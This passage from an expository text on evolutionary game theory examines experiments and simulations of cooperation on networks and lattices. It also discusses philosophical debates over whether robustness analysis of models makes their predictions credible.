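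The size of the network also matters for comparing the experiments:

| Experiment | Players per network | Neighbours | Benefit/cost | Ratio needed | Did fixed neighbours help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 16 | 4 | 3 | 7 | No |
| Rand and colleagues, students | About 8 | 2 | 6 | 3 | Yes |
| Rand and colleagues, online | About 24 | 4 | 6 | 5.5 | Yes, over all favourable combinations |
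| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, lattice | 625 | 4 | 5.67 | 4.0 | No |

Rand and colleagues list six earlier experiments, including that of Traulsen and colleagues, in which the benefit-to-cost ratio was no higher than the number of neighbours. Fixed networks failed to promote cooperation in these experiments, as the rule predicts. In four of the six, players also could not see what their neighbours earned.

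The experiment in Aragon is harder to reconcile with the rule. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues placed 625 players on a lattice and 604 on a network where people had between 2 and 16 neighbours, 3.13 on average. Players each earned 7 for mutual cooperation, 10 for defecting against a cooperator, and nothing when facing a defector. Rand and colleagues calculate that these payoffs are equivalent to a ratio of 5.67, which is above the threshold. Yet over 51 rounds, cooperation fell from about 60% to 30% on both networks. On the uneven network, cooperation showed no significant trend with a player's number of neighbours.

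Several differences in design could explain the disagreement. Rand and colleagues point out that the Aragon experiment had only one group per network, so chance events in one group could have affected the result. The same people also played first with fixed neighbours and then with changing neighbours for 59 rounds. Cooperation in the second phase started near the level at which the first had ended, so the comparison mixes the effect of the network with that of experience. Rand and colleagues instead compared separate groups. In Aragon, cooperating with a defector also cost a player nothing, whereas on the rings every act of cooperation had a cost. No experiment described here varied these features one at a time.

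The rule's success on the rings also does not establish that its mechanism produced the results. The rule assumes that players copy successful neighbours and rarely explore other strategies. But people who meet the same neighbours repeatedly can also reward cooperation and retaliate against defection, which is easier with two neighbours than with six. Rand and colleagues reply that cooperation declined in earlier experiments that also had fixed neighbours. Those experiments show that repetition alone is not enough to sustain cooperation, but reciprocity may still work better when the benefits are large and the neighbours few.

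Network structure can also matter less for people than for simulated players in coordination games. *Coordination on Networks* (Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues, 2013) compared a network of tightly knit groups with a random one. Simulations had predicted that the tightly knit network would reach the efficient outcome more often, but with human players it did not. The simulations agreed with the experiment once the researchers replaced the assumed updating rule with the one the players had used.

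### From a few rounds to the long run

Stationary distributions assume unlimited time and constant parameters. Lim and Neary accept that no experiment can test a prediction about an infinite horizon. Players in their sessions deviated less and less over time, so the share of early rounds spent in each basin is a poor guide to later rounds, even though play moved between basins often enough to suggest measuring it.

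Twenty-five rounds are too few to show whether the decline in exploration among the 400 students would continue or level off, and the long-run outcome could depend on which happens. If the decline continued at the same rate, random choices would fall from 30% of decisions in round 25 to 1% around round 113. Each player would make fewer than eight random choices on average after round 25, however long the game lasted, and the group could settle permanently in a state that depends on its history. If exploration instead levelled off at 5%, the starting point would eventually lose its influence, by the theorem for constant mutation.

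Members of a group influence each other, so there are also fewer independent observations than players. When all three groups in a treatment reach the same outcome, as in the colour experiment, the true probability of that outcome could still be as low as 37% at the 95% confidence level. Many short sessions would narrow this range, but they would only measure how often groups reach an outcome within those rounds, starting from the choices people make when they first see the game.

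Experimenters can instead measure how individuals choose and use those measurements to simulate the long run. The simulation depends on the assumption that people behave the same way in states that the experiment rarely or never reached. That assumption failed within a few rounds on the network where the best reply was to change colour every round.

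## Whether a robust result makes the prediction credible

A result that survives a sensitivity analysis is still a result about a model. Turning it into a prediction about real people or organisms takes an argument like this:

1. The model gives the same outcome at all the parameter values tested.
2. The tested values include those of the real population.
3. Everything held fixed in the tests is either true of the real population or makes no difference to the outcome.
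4. So the real population will show this outcome.

The conclusion follows if all three premises are true, but doubts about them add up. Someone who is 90% sure of each premise may be only 70% sure that all three hold. A sensitivity analysis tests the first premise, and laboratory measurements can support the second. Neither tests the third, about what stayed fixed, and several well-known results have failed because that premise was false.

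### From tested values to real ones

Real parameter values seldom match the tested ones, so the argument also assumes that the result holds between tested values. A theorem can guarantee this, as the one by Antal and colleagues does for every positive selection strength. Simulations leave untested gaps where the result may differ. In Axelrod's model, for example, the norm collapsed most often at a mutation rate between two others at which collapse was much rarer.

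All the real values must also lie within the tested ranges. If each of five ranges has a 90% chance of containing the real value, and these chances are independent, the probability that all five do is only 59%. The mutation rate alone can fall outside the tested range. Lim and Masuda tested their trust game at mutation rates of 0 and 0.01, whereas the estimate for the 400 students was about 0.5.

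Testing every possible value of a parameter removes this problem, but the models tested may still share a false assumption. Houkes and colleagues give an example from Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which members of two groups move around a checkerboard depending on how many of their neighbours belong to their own group. The groups separate even if everyone wants only a third of their neighbours to be from their own group. In an extended version, people consider all squares within a distance R. If a result holds for every R from 1 to the length of the board, we can infer that it holds in a real city only if one of these models is right about the city, and they all share the same checkerboard and the same rule for moving.

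### Updating all at once

In 1992, Nowak and May placed cooperators and defectors on a square lattice. Each player plays a prisoner's dilemma with its eight neighbours and with itself, then adopts the strategy of whichever of these nine players earned the most. Two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector earns T (for temptation) from a cooperator, and all other payoffs are 0. For T between 1.8 and 2, the share of cooperators settled near 32% from most starting points, so the result was robust to initial frequencies.

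In these simulations all players updated simultaneously. Huberman and Glance (1993), in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, repeated one of them on a 99-by-99 lattice, starting with a single defector in the centre. Simultaneous updating reproduced Nowak and May's changing patterns of cooperators and defectors. They then shortened the time steps so that at most one player updated in each, keeping the average number of updates per player the same. Within about a hundred generations everyone defected, and this happened whenever the initial population contained at least one defector.

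The payoffs at the edge of a large square block of defectors help to explain the difference.

- A defector at a corner of the block has five cooperating neighbours and earns 5T. The cooperators next to it also see a cooperator who is surrounded by cooperators and earns 9, including 1 from self-play. Defection therefore spreads at corners if 5T is above 9.
- A defector on a straight side has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3T. It sees cooperators who earn 6, so cooperation spreads along straight sides if 3T is below 6.

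Between 1.8 and 2, cooperators thus gain along straight borders and lose at corners. In *Spatial Games*, Nowak (2006) explains that random updating makes straight borders irregular, which favours defectors.

Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May replied in 1994 that cooperators can survive without simultaneous updating, and they defended the result again in *Robustness of cooperation* (1996). In an example from Nowak, a block of nine cooperators invades a population of defectors even though players update one at a time. This doesn't contradict Huberman and Glance, because T is 1.59 in the example, and when players don't play against themselves, as here, defectors gain at corners only if T is above 1.6.

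Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm (2024), in *Robustness and fragility*, changed the timing and three other assumptions one by one, on a lattice of 81 by 81 players with T = 1.85 and 90% cooperators at the start:

| Change | Cooperators in the long run |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| 4% of choices random | 15% |
| 5% of choices random | 3%, nearly all from the random choices |
| Players update one after another | None |
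| No self-play | None, apart from a few initial clusters |
| Mutual defection pays 0.1 instead of 0 | None, apart from a few initial clusters |

Even 1% random choices removed the surviving clusters in the last two cases. Yet when Izquierdo and colleagues made all the changes together, with 5% random choices, and lowered T to 1.3, cooperators rose from 25% of the population to more than half. The outcome at T = 1.85 is therefore fragile, but the general claim that a lattice can sustain cooperation is not.

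The timing assumption may be true of some populations. Huberman and Glance accept that seasons can synchronize reproduction, but they see no common clock in most social settings. Nowak associates simultaneous updating with non-overlapping generations, as in annual plants, and sequential updating with overlapping ones. Many real populations will be somewhere in between. Izquierdo and colleagues report that cooperation at T = 1.85 disappears if only about 15% of players are out of sync. Huberman and Glance found that it recovers if players respond to outdated payoffs, and that longer delays strengthen the recovery. Grilo and Correia, in *Asynchronous Stochastic Dynamics and the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, argue that modellers should therefore test intermediate levels of synchrony as well as the two extremes.

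### A missing strategy

A modeller also fixes the list of strategies. In *Via Freedom to Coercion*, Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007) asked how people who give up some of their own payoff to punish free riders could become common. They answered that this can happen when people are free to stay out of the game, as in the public goods game with loners described under mutation rate, where punishers prevail 94% of the time in a population of 100.

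The 94% share is robust to changes in some of the model's parameters. Under strong selection only the order of payoffs matters, so the share is the same for any fine between 0.2 and 10. But in the standard model, as *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* describes it, players can fine only those who didn't contribute.

*The evolution of antisocial punishment in optional public goods games* (Rand and Nowak, 2011) removed this restriction. Players can contribute, defect or stay out, and can decide separately whether to punish each of these three types, which gives 3 × 2³ = 24 strategies instead of four. With the full set, they found that punishment no longer increases cooperation. For a wide range of parameters, selection favoured substantial amounts of "antisocial" punishment, which includes the punishment of contributors. Their experiments with people were consistent with the model.

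Adding a single strategy to the original four shows how this can happen. The table gives each strategy's long-run share under strong selection and rare mutation. The payoffs are the same as before, a loner earns 1, and all punishers bear the same cost and impose the same fine.

| Strategies available | Punishers of defectors | All contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators, defectors and loners | – | 25% |
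| The same, plus punishers of defectors | 94% | 96% |
| All of these, plus defectors who fine contributors | 94% | 96% |
| All of these, plus loners who fine contributors | 49% | 50% |

In a population of ordinary loners, two contributors who meet earn 2 each and their strategy spreads. If the three loners in their group fine them, the contributors end up with −1 each and their strategy disappears. Loners who fine contributors are therefore as hard to displace as players who punish defectors, and each type prevails about half the time. Defectors who fine contributors make no difference, because loners displace them as easily as other defectors. García and Traulsen likewise found that selection still favours cooperation if defectors can punish cooperators but loners can't.

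Varying all five parameters of the original game would not reveal the effect of a strategy that the game leaves out. The mutation rate determines how often new strategies appear, but mutation can only introduce strategies that are on the model's list.

### The rule for reproduction

Galan and Izquierdo, who found that Axelrod's norm usually collapses in the long run, also asked whether this depends on how agents reproduce. Axelrod's idea was simply that more successful strategies should spread, and his reproduction rule is only one way to program it. Galan and Izquierdo tried three others:

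- Pick two agents at random and copy the one with the higher payoff, 20 times over.
- Copy agents with probabilities proportional to how far their payoffs exceed the lowest one.
- Make two copies of every agent with at least the average payoff and none of the others, then correct the population size at random.

They consider all three alternatives as faithful to the idea as Axelrod's rule. The norm's chance of survival varied substantially between the rules, and under the first alternative the norm soon collapsed in nearly every run.

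The reason is that the norm is most stable when some violations continue. Each agent's boldness determines how readily it breaks the norm, and its vengefulness is its probability of punishing others. Both can take only eight values between 0 and 1. Where the norm holds, the stable level of boldness is 4/169, and the nearest available value is zero. With no violations there is nobody to punish, so vengefulness no longer affects payoffs and can drift by chance. If it is low when the next violation occurs, the norm collapses. The three alternative rules add more randomness to reproduction than Axelrod's does, so vengefulness drifts faster.

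The reproduction rule can reverse the effect of a parameter. Galan and Izquierdo found that, under Axelrod's rule, the norm collapses much sooner if the mutation rate falls from 0.01 to 0.001, because vengefulness has more time to drift before a new mutation brings back violations. Mahmoud and colleagues changed the rule in a way that removed this drift, which explains why the norm held in their version at a mutation rate of 0.0001.

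Galan and Izquierdo also question the payoffs. In one round an agent can gain 3 by breaking the norm, but it can lose up to 171 in punishments for this and up to 3,078 for failing to punish others. It is hard to think of a real norm with such proportions.

### What a failed test establishes

Each of these cases refutes a claim about a model, which takes only one counterexample. The claim that "cooperation persists on a lattice at T = 1.85" is incomplete unless it specifies the timing of updates, and we can see this without knowing whether real players update simultaneously. Robustness analysis is therefore most reliable for finding fragile claims.

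A second use is to identify the assumption responsible for a result. This takes more than a failed test. At T = 1.85, cooperation disappears without self-play, so one might conclude that self-play is what sustains it. The calculation for corners and straight borders gives a different picture:

| Version of the game | Defectors gain at corners if T is above | Cooperators gain along straight borders if T is below |
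|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.80 | 2.00 |
| No self-play | 1.60 | 1.67 |
| Mutual defection pays 0.1 | 1.72 | 1.80 |

Removing self-play or adding a small payoff for mutual defection shifts and narrows the range of T in which cooperators and defectors coexist. Only the original range includes T = 1.85, so a researcher who tested each change at that value alone would wrongly conclude that it eliminates coexistence. Varying T together with each assumption would have revealed the shift.

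Comparing very different models can serve the same purpose. Houkes and colleagues describe a model of scientists exchanging arguments that failed to reproduce findings from earlier models of how scientists share information. The developers of the newer model compared its assumptions with those of the earlier ones, and could then say more precisely which kinds of research the earlier findings apply to.

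Whether successful tests can also raise confidence in a prediction is much more controversial.

### Can false models agree on a truth?

The biologist Richard Levins argued in 1966 that robust results can make a prediction credible. He recommended studying a problem with several models that share a biological assumption but make different simplifications. If they all lead to similar results, he thought, we can accept those results even though each model's simplifications are false.

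Agreement between results is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. If three instruments each give a false reading 20% of the time, for unrelated reasons, all three are wrong together in only 0.8% of cases, so their agreement is strong evidence. If a shared faulty part causes all their errors, they are wrong together 20% of the time.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that models are not like independent instruments. According to Houkes and colleagues, Orzack and Sober argued that competing models of the same thing can't be logically independent, because if one is true, the others are false. They also argued that a shared result may come from something the models have in common and be no evidence about the world. If we know that one of the models is true, a result they all share must be true. But modellers usually know that all of them are false in some respect.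 Orzack and Sober therefore called robustness analysis a non-empirical form of confirmation that works only under unusual circumstances.

Weisberg (2006), in *Robustness Analysis*, defended the practice by proposing a different target for confirmation, a conditional called a robust theorem. The modeller identifies the core that the agreeing models share and states that if a real system has this core, and nothing else interferes, it will show the result. Weisberg argues that such theorems have some confirmation even without direct evidence.

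This leaves fewer fixed assumptions to worry about, but someone still has to find the right core. For the survival of cooperators, the core must include the specific copying rule as well as interaction with neighbours, because under the pairwise comparison rule weak selection opposes cooperation however few neighbours players have. The core one might propose from Nowak and May's simulations, that players interact with neighbours and copy successful ones, is therefore too small. The modeller must then show empirically that the real population has the larger core.

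Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova renewed the objection in 2011. They argue that models in economics and biology share many assumptions known to be false, and that a test that leaves these in place can't show that the result holds without them. Even changing the whole mathematical framework doesn't solve the problem, because the new model must share some central assumptions with the old one to count as a model of the same thing.

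Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni accept much of this but draw a milder conclusion. They distinguish substantial assumptions, which describe the causes, from tractability assumptions, which only make the mathematics manageable. In evolutionary games, "people copy those who earn more" is a substantial assumption, while an infinite population is usually a tractability assumption. If a result still holds when the modeller swaps one tractability assumption for another, it is less likely to be an artefact of either. This should make us more confident in the result, provided the substantial assumptions are reasonably realistic and we have evidence for them.

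That seems right, and it also explains why the two sides don't address each other's arguments. Robustness can show that some of the fixed assumptions in the argument at the start of this section make no difference, which removes a reason for doubt. It isn't evidence that the remaining assumptions are true.

### How evidence for one result can support another

Lehtinen (2015), in *Allocating confirmation with derivational robustness*, shows more exactly how robustness and evidence can work together. A model usually has several results, some of which we can check against data. A result that matches the data supports an untested prediction only if both depend on the same assumptions, and robustness tests help to find out whether they do.

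His example is a simplified history of climate models, which all predict future warming:

1. One model reproduces past temperatures correctly, but Arctic summer sea ice melts too slowly in it. At this stage the failure might count against the warming prediction as much as the success counts for it.
2. A second model with other components for the atmosphere and sea ice also predicts warming. The prediction therefore doesn't need those components of the first model.
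3. A third model has better atmosphere and sea-ice components but is otherwise like the first. It gets the ice right, still reproduces past temperatures and still predicts warming.

The replaced components now seem to have caused the failure with sea ice. The features the models share, including the effect of greenhouse gases, account for both the past temperatures and the predicted warming. The temperature record therefore supports the prediction more strongly than before, even without new temperature data.

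On this account, agreement between models confirms nothing until modellers have compared at least one of the models' results with data. Robustness can even count against a prediction if it shows that the prediction depends on the same assumptions as a result that turned out to be wrong.

Many models predict that a fixed network helps cooperation. Modellers have varied the network and selection strength but kept the assumption that people copy neighbours who earn more. Experiments have found little such copying. If the prediction depends on copying, showing that it holds on more networks ties it more closely to an assumption that seems to be false of people. The prediction might still be true for another reason, such as reciprocity between neighbours.

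Lehtinen discusses a weakness in reasoning by elimination. Two models may give the same result because each makes a different false assumption, and modellers may then wrongly attribute the result to the core the models share. To check for this, they can combine the assumptions in other ways and see whether the result persists. With six assumptions in two versions each, this takes up to 64 models. The approach is feasible for most evolutionary games, but not for climate models with thousands of assumptions.

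### Which game to test

The modeller has to choose a game before running any of these tests. The philosopher Philip Kitcher objected to evolutionary explanations of fairness on the grounds that several games are equally reasonable models of it but lead to quite different outcomes. Under the replicator equation, cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma die out if there are any defectors at the start, whereas fair players usually take over in the cake-cutting game that Skyrms studied. A result that depends on which of these two games the modeller picks is not robust in any interesting sense.

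Ernst (2005), in *Robustness and Conceptual Analysis in Evolutionary Game Theory*, replies that the choice is less arbitrary than it looks. Out of infinitely many games, researchers keep returning to the same few, which suggests that they have a common idea in mind. Ernst tries to state it by defining a class of "fairness games" with three conditions:

- The game has an unfair outcome that rational players might reach. More precisely, it survives when one repeatedly deletes strategies that are never better and sometimes worse than another.
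- It has a different outcome that is fair, which rational players may or may not reach.
- The fair outcome is Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody could earn more without someone else earning less.

An explanation of fairness would then be robust if its mechanism favoured the fair outcome throughout this class. Ernst includes the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt, cake-cutting and the ultimatum game, but excludes matching pennies, in which one player wins a coin if both show the same side and the other wins it if they don't.

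The proposal asks for the right kind of test, but the conditions establish less than Ernst suggests. He says that an equal split is the only Pareto efficient outcome in a bargaining game, but by his own definition every division that uses up the whole cake is efficient, including one that gives everything to a single player. In matching pennies, too, every outcome is efficient and survives the deletion of strategies. Only a prior judgement that none of these outcomes is fair keeps the game out of the class. The modeller therefore still has to define fairness before applying the mathematics.

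Ernst is also too quick to conclude that spatial structure is largely irrelevant to cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. It mattered a great deal on Nowak and May's lattice, though only for some values of the temptation payoff and some updating rules. A test over a class of games therefore also needs to vary the parameters and updating rules within each game, because a result for one version of a game may not hold for the others.

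### When the thing to be explained is itself robust

Robustness has a different role when the aim is to explain something that has already happened. A model can explain a single event even if it produces that event from only a few starting points, as long as the population could have started at one of them. If the same outcome has appeared many times from different starting points, the explanation must also account for that.

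Suppose that ten societies began with different customs for dividing goods and all ended up with equal division. In the ten-dime game with random meetings, about 62% of starting points lead there. If the societies' starting points were independent and spread evenly over the possibilities, the probability that all ten would reach equal division is less than 1%. With fixed neighbours on a lattice, equal division was reached at least 99.5% of the time, so the probability for all ten is at least 95%. The lattice model explains the pattern much better because its outcome is robust to initial frequencies.

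A larger basin of attraction doesn't always make a model more credible. If only six of the ten societies had reached equal division, the model with random meetings would explain the pattern better, because the lattice model predicts almost no exceptions. Skyrms disagrees with D'Arms and colleagues partly about which of these patterns resembles human history, and calculating basins can't settle that question.

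Cooperation occurs among bacteria, which inherit their strategies, and among people, who can learn theirs. A model with well-tested parameters might explain either case, but to explain both, its result must hold whether strategies are inherited or learned. This structural robustness shows only how cooperation could have evolved in both cases. Evidence about the bacteria and the people is needed to show whether it did evolve that way.
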